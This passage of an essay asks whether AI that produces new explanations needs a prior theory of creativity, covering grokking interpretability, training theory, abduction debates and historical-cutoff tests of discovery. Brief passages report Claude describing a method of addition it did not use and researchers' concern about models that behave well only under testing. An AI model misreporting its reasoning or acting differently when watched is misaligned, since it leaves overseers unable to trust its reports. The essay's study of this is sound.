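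The method it had learned is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock. Nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees from the top and five hours is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, or two o'clock. The network does not store the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, so it has to combine them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

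With x = 270° and y = 150°, this is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Ten o'clock has the same cosine, so the network also uses the matching rule for sines. That rule gives 0.87, the sine for two o'clock, whereas the sine for ten o'clock is −0.87.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score based on the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is correct. One circle would not separate the answers well. On the circle where each step is a turn of 14/113, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles with different steps and adds the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

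Nobody had programmed any of this. Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, noticed that the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular patterns. Neel Nanda then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into simple waves. The table that turns input labels into numbers could have used 56 different frequencies, but only six had much strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those. When Nanda followed the waves further in, he found combinations such as

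44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y

which is nearly 44 times the right-hand side of the rule.

A pattern like this might be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the answers much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with the formulas they thought those units computed, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left every answer unchanged. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

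They could then explain the sudden jump. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circular method gradually formed while the test score hardly moved. The score jumped only when the network lost the memorised answers. Large numbers in the network were penalised throughout training, and the circular method needs smaller numbers than memorising does. Without that penalty or something like it, the jump did not happen.

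Later studies show how far the finding extends. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that weighs earlier tokens, can use a different method. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that generates pictures of the answers also uses waves and the trigonometric rules. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the finding to design networks that should skip the long memorising phase. As with steam engines, understanding has started to guide construction after the first machine already worked.

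This network is not a counterexample to premise 1, because its makers understood addition. But it acquired a method they had not thought of giving it, and they found out what the method was only by studying the network after training.

### A parable about calculators

In 2007 Yudkowsky had made fun of the idea of getting a calculator this way. His parable *Artificial Addition* describes people who can add sheep in their heads but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators contain long lists of sums that experts have typed in, and give an error message for 200 + 200. One character wants more facts, another wants faster machines, and a third wants to copy evolution. A fourth proposes neural networks, because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them".

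Yudkowsky thought they were all avoiding the real problem, that they didn't understand arithmetic. He compared them to people shooting blindfolded at a distant target and wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." That is very close to premise 1. In *The world where LLMs are possible*, an admirer of the parable admits that it "aged not so well" once language models appeared.

The comparison with archery leaves out the person who judges each shot. People who can add sheep can check a calculator's answers, so they could tell the archer how far each arrow missed, and training needs little more than that. The website of Yudkowsky's later book relies on two of the proposals he mocked, gradient descent and evolution.

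A defender of the parable can still fairly object that Nanda's network could not add 200 + 200. It answered sums it had never seen, but they all used the same 113 labels, and it could not read a larger number. General addition, which works for numbers of any length, is a harder test. The parable also ends by warning that clever ways round one's ignorance lead to "shooting yourself in the foot", and this warning applies whether or not they work. A commenter on the parable compared AGI to the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be very unfortunate.

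### How much researchers can trace in 2026

Nanda and colleagues did a lot of work by hand to understand a network that did one kind of sum. Large language models do many things, and the same unit often takes part in unrelated ones. To deal with this, Anthropic's researchers in *Circuit Tracing* train a substitute that imitates parts of the model but has components that people find easier to interpret. They then follow the steps through the substitute for a particular piece of text.

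Some of their results were surprising. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary from 2025, reports that when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it chose the last word of a line before writing the words that led to it. The summary also describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. So people can't find out how a model works just by asking it. The summary says of Anthropic's own models that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

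The work has advanced since then, but a full account is still far off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the field "far from a complete science of model internals" and leaves open whether methods that succeed on narrow behaviours and small networks will work on the largest ones. Barez and colleagues add that explanations of a network's workings are often incomplete, and that current methods have trouble with behaviour spread over many tokens. This limitation is serious because a long proof or a plan for tidying a kitchen spans thousands of tokens.

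### How far the theory of training has come

A theory of training would not say how a particular network adds. It would predict what training does in general, and parts of it already exist. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to the amount of computing used to train it. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers measured a relation of roughly this form:

loss = A / computing^0.05

where A is a constant. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and so reduces it by 11 per cent. Developers use such laws to decide how large a network to train before they spend the money. But as Simon and colleagues write, nobody knows why the relation holds or can reliably calculate the exponent in advance. The law is like the Wrights' formula for lift, which they could use without knowing why a wing lifts.

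Theorists understand some other parts better, including how large a step gradient descent can safely take. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl in some direction, with curvature h. At a distance x from the bottom, the slope is hx, so a step of size s takes the program to

x − shx = (1 − sh)x

If sh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. For the program that learned to convert temperatures, the loss has a greatest curvature of about 4.8, so the step size of 0.1 was safe, but a step size above about 0.42 (2/4.8) would have made the loss grow without limit.

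When a large network is trained with the simplest form of gradient descent, the curvature usually rises to about 2/s, where s is the step size, and then stays close to that value, at the edge of what is stable. Theorists can now explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks. Another piece of theory lets builders find a good step size on a small network and use it on a large one.

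Simon and colleagues expect the open problems they list to be solved within a decade. But the theory they hope for would describe averages, such as the loss over a whole body of text. Two networks may have the same loss even though only one of them can add.

### Predicting where a system will fail

If we don't know how a system works, it is hard to predict where it will fail. We can know that the temperature program is correct at 90 °C without testing it there, but the only way to find out whether a large network will handle a given input is usually to try it.

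Testing a system provides some evidence of its reliability. If it passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will meet, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a system that failed that often would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. But a 0.3 per cent failure rate over ten million uses still means 30,000 failures, and we cannot tell from the calculation which uses will fail. Nor does the calculation apply to situations unlike those in the tests. Barez and colleagues are particularly concerned about a model that behaves well under testing and differently elsewhere, since tests of behaviour alone may never expose it.

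Even in a system as tiny as the addition network, scores can fail to reflect changes inside. For thousands of passes, the network's scores on both sets of sums hardly changed while a new method was forming. Someone who watched only those scores would have had no reason to expect the jump. Nanda and colleagues could see the method forming because by then they knew what to measure, but even they could not predict when the jump would come.

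*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the dispute between LeCun and Rahimi, compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s. The inventor of a cipher could show that it turned a message into gibberish and that friends had failed to read it, but not that an enemy would fail. The ciphers did work, in a sense, and sometimes for a long time.

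Not knowing when a prover will go wrong does little harm where a proof checker catches the mistakes. The same ignorance does much more harm when a robot is reaching for a tap, or when someone asks a language model a question because they don't know the answer.

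## 2025 and 2026: reasons for thinking explanation is a different case

When a machine tries to explain something that nobody yet understands, there is no equivalent of Lean to catch its mistakes. This is the most serious reason for thinking that the reply from existing systems does not apply to explanations, and it is close to what Deutsch argued in 2012 and 2019. Other writers have since offered reasons that do not depend on the lack of a checker.

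### A judge that is wrong one time in a hundred

With a perfect proof checker, a user can get reliable results from a program that is right only once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose that the program proposes explanations at the same success rate, and that the judge accepts every correct idea but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, 100 are correct, and the judge accepts them all. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. The share of accepted ideas that are correct is

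100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Making more attempts does not help, because it adds correct and wrong ideas in the same proportion. Training suffers as well. If the program earns a reward whenever the judge accepts an idea, ten rewards in every eleven go to wrong ideas, and the program learns to produce more of whatever fooled the judge.

A second test with the same error rate would let through only about 10 of the 999 wrong ideas, provided its mistakes were independent of the first test's, so 91 per cent of the survivors would be correct. Better ideas would also help. If one idea in ten were correct, 92 per cent of those accepted by the original judge alone would be correct. So the judge need not be perfect, but the less often the program is right, the better the judge has to be. Independent tests are also hard to arrange, since a wrong theory whose elegance persuades one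 physicist may well persuade others.

### What could judge an explanation

Experiment is the strictest candidate, but it can be slow. In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch gives the example of an astronomer who has to launch a satellite and wait three years for the data, and a faster computer would not shorten that wait.

Two explanations of the same kind can look equally good until somebody tests what they predict. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. In 1859 he reported a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and again suggested unseen matter, this time near the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

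Simplicity is easier to apply, because a program can calculate some versions of it. It also comes closest to turning "hard to vary" into a number. Suppose one theory has an adjustable part with 100 equally likely settings, each predicting a different outcome, while its rival predicts a single outcome, which then happens. That outcome had a probability of 1/100 under the adjustable theory and 1 under the rival, so by the ordinary rules of probability the evidence favours the rival by 100 to 1.

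This penalises theories that could have fitted anything, but it does not penalise the Demeter myth, because replacing the goddess leaves the prediction of cold winters unchanged. A penalty for length would remove the goddess, but it would also favour the bare statement that winters are cold. There is no agreed way for a program to compute which parts of an explanation contribute to the explaining.

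That leaves human critics, who are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Mathematicians relied on them for centuries anyway. De Toffoli and Duede point out that the proofs people write are often incomplete, full of unstated assumptions and, "not infrequently, peppered with small mistakes". Mathematics still makes progress, partly because critics with different backgrounds check the same work for years, which is roughly the series of independent tests that the arithmetic requires.

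No human critic can read 100,000 ideas, but a program might learn from past criticism which ideas are likely to survive it, as AlphaProof learned to estimate how many steps of a proof remained. Its builders would not need to know how good critics judge ideas, but they would have to establish that the program was reliable on ideas unlike those it had learned from, which is much harder than establishing that Lean is reliable. Explanations are a harder case than proofs because they have no perfect judge, but this does not show that builders must understand creativity first.

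### Larson and the wet carpet

Another objection is that machines cannot come up with the explanation in the first place. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who gave abduction its name, illustrated it with beans. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful comes from the bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If several handfuls turn out white, we may generalise that all the beans in the bag are. But if we find white beans on a table near the bag, we may guess that they came out of it, which would explain the beans but may be wrong.

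Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, built a case against AGI on this distinction in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that ordinary intelligence constantly depends on abduction, that AI had mechanised only deduction and induction, and that no combination of those two yields abduction. Any fact has endlessly many possible causes, and which of them are worth considering may depend on anything a person knows. Larson thought nobody had a workable idea of how to program this. He was applying the understanding-first argument to one kind of inference.

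Since then, language models have become quite good at much everyday abduction. Asked why a carpet is wet, a model will suggest a leaking radiator or an open window, and it will drop the window if told it hasn't rained. Larson could answer that the training text is full of such explanations, but people's everyday guesses also draw on familiar causes, and the guess about the beans involves no new cause. Peirce used "abduction" both for picking out a known cause and for thinking of a new one. Larson's argument was mostly about common sense, where the machines have improved most, so it now needs to rest on the ability to think of new causes.

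### Einstein without an error to reduce

Zahavy (2026) makes this narrower case in *LLMs can't jump*. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop AlphaProof, takes his title from a letter in which Albert Einstein drew a diagram of discovery for his friend Maurice Solovine. A curved line represents the jump from experience up to a set of axioms, which according to Einstein no logical path can reach from experience. Logic then leads from the axioms down to consequences that people can compare with experience.

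Zahavy argues against the view, which he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of compression, a search for a short program that reproduces the observations. A machine that worked this way would need observations that the existing theory predicts badly, and Einstein had hardly any. In Newton's theory, a body has one mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls it and another that determines how hard it is to accelerate. Newton had shown by experiment that the two are equal to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed this to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit.

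That anomaly was tiny. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times a century, which comes to 538 million seconds of arc. (A full circle is 1,296,000.) In the same time its orbit swung round by 43 seconds more than Newton's theory could account for:

43 / 538,000,000 ≈ 0.00000008

The slopes that gradient descent follows shrink as the errors shrink. Zahavy argues that a program trained to predict the planets' motions from Newton's laws would therefore have had "no gradient to drive the system toward a foundational restructuring of spacetime". He doubts that a preference for simplicity would have helped, because adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan is a small patch, whereas curved geometry makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

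Einstein began instead by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. When he lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they were falling on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which is known as the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks Einstein could reason this way only because he knew what falling and being pushed feel like, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. Zahavy recommends world models, programs that simulate physical surroundings and respond to actions, so that a machine could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens.

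He concedes that a current model could plausibly do the rest of the work, deriving general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even have done it faster than Einstein. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake. A program could look for that kind of mistake by dropping its assumptions one after another.

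Zahavy's argument is weakest where he infers from a small error that there is no signal. By 1900 astronomers knew the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to within a few seconds of arc. It was many times larger than the measurement uncertainty, so a program that compared the discrepancy with the uncertainty would have detected it. But the comparison would not have shown what to change, and adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan would have removed the error as well as any other change. Zahavy's point about the direction of the search is therefore stronger than his point about the size of the loss.

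Einstein also had another kind of error to work on, a contradiction between two theories. In Newton's theory, if the sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once. Under special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, no influence from the sun can reach us sooner than its light, which takes about eight minutes. Zahavy accepts that a program might find such contradictions as it finds bugs in software, but he thinks choosing the right repair takes something more. Still, consistency is a partial test of a theory, and it needs no new data. Researchers can also test the whole claim by training a model only on texts available at Einstein's starting point and seeing what physics it produces.

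Even if Zahavy is right about language models, his paper gives little support to premise 1, because he tells engineers to build a simulator rather than wait for a theory of Einstein's mind.

### Guessing without a body

In *Abduction Without a Body*, Michael Farmer (2026) replies that at least one sort of abduction does not require a body. Farmer calls it identity abduction, which means guessing that two structures from different fields are the same and saying exactly which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

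Farmer describes an example from 10 July 2026, in which someone showed Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a figure from a theory of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. The person asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and see whether their sources suggested improvements to the theory. The model remarked that one panel followed a drawing convention that astronomers use when they map how the gravity of unseen matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. The convention uses short lines that, like the quantity they represent, are unchanged by half a turn. The model then proposed that the memory theory's central mathematics is equivalent to the Kaiser–Squires method, which astronomers use to turn those distortions into a map of mass.

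One can check this. Physicists break a pattern on a sphere into components numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with finer detail at higher numbers. Apart from a constant factor, both constructions multiply each component by

(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2)

For ℓ = 2 this is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and for ℓ = 3 it is 120. For ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 it is zero, so both constructions lose the same two components.

Farmer acknowledges that one episode can show only a little. A person chose the strategy of looking for similar pictures, the checks came from the same session as the guess, and the equivalence may not be new. He has designed a benchmark of 30 figures, including decoys where, for example, one added arrowhead destroys the symmetry. It penalises false discoveries more than missed ones, which is sensible because wrong ideas quickly overwhelm an imperfect judge. He has not yet published any results.

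If one agrees that the case was abduction, it counts against the claim that all abduction needs a body. It is much weaker evidence about explanation, because Farmer does not expect his method to produce mechanistic explanations or hypotheses about causes, which are most of what Deutsch means by explanation.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a human example. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

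E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. At high frequencies a single unit costs more than heat can usually supply. If it is ten times the typical thermal energy, each mode of vibration holds on average only about 1/2,200 of what the classical theory gives it. No sensation of falling or pushing led Planck to this. Balani and Panda also report a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route from quantum field theory. That theory did not exist in 1907, however, so the route was not open to Einstein.

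Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that language models lack something. They think Planck gave up the classical assumptions because the consequences of keeping them had become intolerable. In their view, a system can generate a new axiom only if it suffers a greater physical penalty for a larger error. A language model in use consumes the same energy on a false sentence as on a true one. They cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a model with 70 billion parameters answered every familiar physics question correctly but only 17 per cent of those that went well beyond its likely training, while a measure of its uncertainty hardly changed.

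That result is a real warning about relying on a model to judge its own guesses, but it is weak support for the theory of cost. Balani and Panda do not show that Planck's brain used more energy while he believed something false, and they acknowledge that his history is not a direct measurement. Training already makes errors consequential, since larger errors generally change a network's numbers more. Their history is also too simple. In October 1900 Planck learned of new measurements that contradicted the accepted formula, found a formula that fitted them, and then spent some weeks looking for a reason why it should be true. He later called the assumption he settled on "an act of desperation". He was not mainly reacting to a prediction of infinite energy, which physicists named the "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. This version fits Deutsch's argument rather better, because Planck already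 had a formula that predicted the data and went on to look for an explanation.

### Learning from people and learning from results

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models learn by imitation to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. On his view they have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens after they answer can show them they were wrong. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on Go, illustrated the danger of relying on imitation. A machine trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. To get beyond the thinking it was trained on, a machine would have to make predictions, act on them and see the results.

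A program that imitates people can do better than they do. Suppose 101 chess players have to choose between two moves, and each finds the better one 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A program that learns from all of them and plays the more popular move will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. A program that learned astronomy this way in 1870 might well have listed Vulcan, which does not exist, as a planet.

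The more important objection is that developers no longer train models by imitation alone, but also by trial and reward on problems where a program can check the answer. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good starting point for such training. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly described predicting text as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives a newborn zebra much of what it needs to run soon after birth. Starting from imitation did not confine DeepMind's AlphaGo to what people knew. It first copied strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

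Sutton expects the human starting point to eventually become a hindrance, and results in Go partly support this. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Sutton also regards mathematics as a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of given assumptions without observing anything, but has to learn about the physical world from experience.

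He objects to one way of training and proposes another. A defender of the understanding-first argument cannot use his objection without also accepting that a machine might learn to discover by trial and error. His proposal still leaves open what would judge an explanation. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable results, such as the strength of a new material. Such results can show that a recipe works, but a program could find a strong alloy without understanding why it is strong.

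### Deciding what counts as data

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, thinks all of this is a search for intelligence in the wrong place. His essay *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, written shortly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September 2026, locates intelligence in groups. English exists in the society that speaks it, he says, and a person picks up a group's knowledge as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. According to the magazine's summary of the essay, scientists facing an unforeseen problem have to invent new language for it together, and a machine that is not involved with them can never make a genuine discovery.

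His example is BACON, a program from around 1980 that rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. It worked by looking for quantities that stay constant. Let D be a planet's distance from the sun and P the time it takes to go round, both compared with the Earth's. For Jupiter, D is 5.20 and P is 11.86. Both are larger for outer planets, so BACON tried the ratio D/P, which falls from 1 for the Earth to 0.44 for Jupiter. Since D rises while D/P falls, it multiplied them to get D²/P, which rises to 2.28. It then multiplied the falling quantity by the rising one:

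(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

This comes to 1.00 for both planets and for the others. But somebody had given BACON a clean table of distances and times. Kepler had to work out such numbers from records of where the planets appeared in the sky, and decide which records to trust. Collins says machines do well where scientists have settled what the objects and relationships are, as in chess or protein folding, and that much of science consists of settling this.

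This describes well what many impressive results leave out, but it is less convincing as an argument that machines must always leave it out. Collins allows that language models can nearly pass for members of the groups whose language they use, and when he asks whether anyone can build a full imitation of human intelligence, he answers "Not yet". A model that took part in a laboratory's arguments for a year, with access to its instruments, would be in a different position from BACON. Nor does the argument require anyone to understand how a community invents its language. Children join such communities even though their parents have no theory of how they do it.

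### A theorem about learning

If Iris van Rooij and her colleagues are right, no amount of training or company will be enough. Their paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) claims to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave and may use any learning method. She must find a program, below some fixed length, that does even slightly better than chance at behaving as a person would. They show that if she could do this quickly, she could also quickly solve an NP-hard problem. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. The time needed may, for example, double with every item added, so a method that takes a billion steps for 30 items would take about 10³⁰ for 100.

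Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, found an unjustified assumption in the proof. The theorem concerns a method that would work for any pattern of situations and behaviour in the data, including the hardest. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier than the hardest ones. Schools produce timetables every year, for example, even though timetabling is also NP-hard in general.

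How hard something is to learn depends heavily on which possibilities the learner can rule out in advance. Suppose a hidden rule turns 20 yes-or-no inputs, which have 1,048,576 possible combinations, into a yes or a no. If the rule could be anything at all, we could see half a million examples and still know nothing about the remaining combinations. If it depends on only three of the 20 inputs, there are at most 291,840 candidate rules, which a computer can try in a moment, and 130 random examples will eliminate all the wrong ones at least 99 times in 100. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who wants to repair the proof must define "human-like" precisely and take account of the kinds of pattern that particular learning systems favour, and neither task will be easy.

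If the theorem applied to real people and real networks, it would apply to conversation as well as to explanation. Van Rooij and her colleagues accept this, and call existing systems "decoys" that only look human-like. But someone who wants an explanation of dark matter does not need the system that produces it to behave like a person.

### Altman's question

Deutsch has said what would change his mind. On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman asked him whether it would be enough if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity. Windows Central reports that Altman's hypothetical model could also tell the story of its discovery, including "why it decided to work on that", but "still just looked like a language model output". SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* gives Deutsch's answer: "I think it would, yes."

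Deutsch can accept Altman's case and still reject tests that have a fixed criterion for success or a judge to fool, because in Altman's case people would hear an explanation of a discovery and criticise it as they would any other. According to The Decoder, Deutsch cares about the story because he holds that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and not about turning them mechanically into actions.

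The story would need checking, though. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method, which it had not used. A model that solved quantum gravity might likewise give a plausible but false account of why it took up the problem. A good story is therefore not sufficient evidence on its own that the model thinks. A false one would not prove that it doesn't, since people also misreport their reasons.

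Deutsch's answer affects premise 1 because he has agreed, perhaps without intending to, on an event that could refute the understanding-first argument. In the interview with Sana, he says the sign of AGI "wouldn't be in the machine". It would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, and a program would follow. But GPT-8, as Altman describes it, might come from more training of the present kind, with no such book or paper. If it did, and Deutsch accepted it as an AGI, he would have to accept that engineers had programmed the creation of explanations without understanding how explanations are created.

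Some critics doubt that David Deutsch's followers would accept a refutation of his view. According to a blog post, *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, the idea of a universal explainer predicts that no system other than a person will ever achieve open-ended explanation, and Hall protects this prediction by calling it philosophy. If Deutsch would call any machine that succeeded a person, the prediction is true by definition and cannot fail. His claim about how people will achieve AGI, however, could turn out to be false. In the Spectator article *David Deutsch*, Colwell (2025) quotes him in December 2025 as saying that the field is "nowhere near" AGI and that existing language models "are not the way to achieve it".

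This is his latest known statement on the question, and it came before the mathematical results of 2026. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls a fellow researcher telling him, within a week of the Riemann proof, that AI cannot be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The complaint may be fair to his colleague, but it would not be fair to Deutsch, who had made the choice of problem part of the standard well before the proof. The proof falls short of that standard because Riemann posed the problem in 1859, Anthropic's researchers set Claude to work on it, and Alpöge gave the account of how they found the proof.

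## 2026: tests of whether models produce new explanations

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because the theory is already known, people can judge the model's attempt far more easily than an attempt to explain dark matter. The cutoff is needed because modern language models are trained on texts that contain the theory.

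### Which year to stop at

According to *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, Hassabis has also described a version that stops in 1901 and aims at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The choice of year makes a large difference, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, about half of what he calculated in 1915. So a 1911 library that includes the German physics journals already contains the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach for language models. The remaining work was largely mathematics, which he thinks a current model could plausibly do.

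The 1901 version is harder to pass, and also harder to score. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths and found no sign that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, by the factor

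√(1 − v²/c²)

The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second and light at about 300,000, so v/c is 1/10,000 and a metre rod would shrink by five billionths of a metre. Special relativity has the same formula for this contraction but explains it differently. In special relativity there is no absolute time, and observers in relative motion measure different lengths and durations. By 1905 Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the same equations as Einstein but still believed in the ether. A judge who compared only equations or predictions could not tell their theory from Einstein's.

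The columnist expects a model to fail the 1901 test because it would notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of light but look for a repair within the old framework, with no urge to question the framework itself. That may be right, but the same was true of nearly every physicist alive in 1901. Deutsch counts all people as universal explainers, including the many who would never have thought of relativity, so a machine that failed in this way might still be a universal explainer.

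In May 2026 a group of five researchers published a more careful procedure, the Einstein Test. The builders submit their system, and a committee then chooses a historical discovery that the system has not seen and assembles everything people knew before it. The testers describe the unsolved problem, taking care not to point out clues whose importance became obvious only later. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, a team supplies the data. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. (By that standard, Lorentz's equations might pass for Einstein's.)

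In such a test, people pose the problem and carry out the experiments, while the machine proposes the explanation and may choose the experiments. The group also wants a second stage, in which a system that has passed gets all of today's knowledge and works on an open question. The testers would then have no known answer to compare with the system's explanation, so they would have to rely on the same imperfect judges that any new explanation faces.

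### Models that have not read the twentieth century

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test with Machina Mirabilis, a model with about 3.3 billion adjustable numbers. Hla trained it on roughly 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then described to it some of the observations that led to quantum theory and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, as 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese summary of a feature in *Nature*. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, but it mostly failed, producing phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

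The remark about pulses is close to the idea that Einstein published in 1905, but it leaves out the part that does the explaining. Einstein supposed that light of frequency ν also comes in Planck's units of hν, and that an electron absorbs one unit at a time. If it takes an energy W to get out of the metal, the electron leaves with at most

hν − W

For potassium, W, the minimum energy needed to free an electron, is about 2.3 electronvolts. A unit of violet light carries about 3.1, so electrons come out with up to 0.8. A unit of red light carries about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons, however bright it is. Someone who knows only that light comes in separate pulses can't derive any of this, because they don't know how much energy a pulse has or why colour should matter.

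The idea may also have come from the training text. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes argued that X-rays, discovered two years earlier, were a long series of independent pulses in the ether, and the model may have applied this idea to light. Doing so would still be a reasonable guess, since scientists often borrow from neighbouring subjects. But seeing its promise took a reader who already knew about photons, and a physicist in 1900 might have overlooked it.

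Hla therefore posed the problems and supplied the evidence, including in one case the thought experiment that had set Einstein on the right path. The model did badly even with that help, but we can infer little from that about larger models. It was trained on about 22 billion tokens, and developers now use many trillions. *GPT-1905*, which Hla wrote under the user name mhla, describes a later model that Hla trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. That model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or some 1,500 words, so a long derivation would not fit. We could learn much from such a failure only if we knew that a model of the same size trained on modern text could do comparable reasoning, and it probably can't.

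Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) made such a comparison in *Introducing talkie*. They trained two models of identical design, each with 13 billion adjustable numbers, one on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 and the other on the modern web. The model trained on the older text did worse on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 closed only about half the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

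Part of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in converting scans of old pages to text. For a given amount of computing, a model trained on text from the usual conversion programs reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70 per cent. Newer programs read the pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts.

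Modern facts also entered the training text because libraries misdate documents and publishers add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, yet an earlier version of Talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If one token in a million comes from after the cutoff date, the training text includes 260,000 such tokens, enough for several accounts of relativity.

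The conversational version had another source of contamination, because its builders used one Claude model to rate its answers during training and another to hold practice conversations with it. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post on the release, Willison (2026) concludes that the chat model is therefore not entirely pure. Before crediting such a model with a discovery, testers would have to rule out that its training contained hints of the answer as well as outright statements of it.

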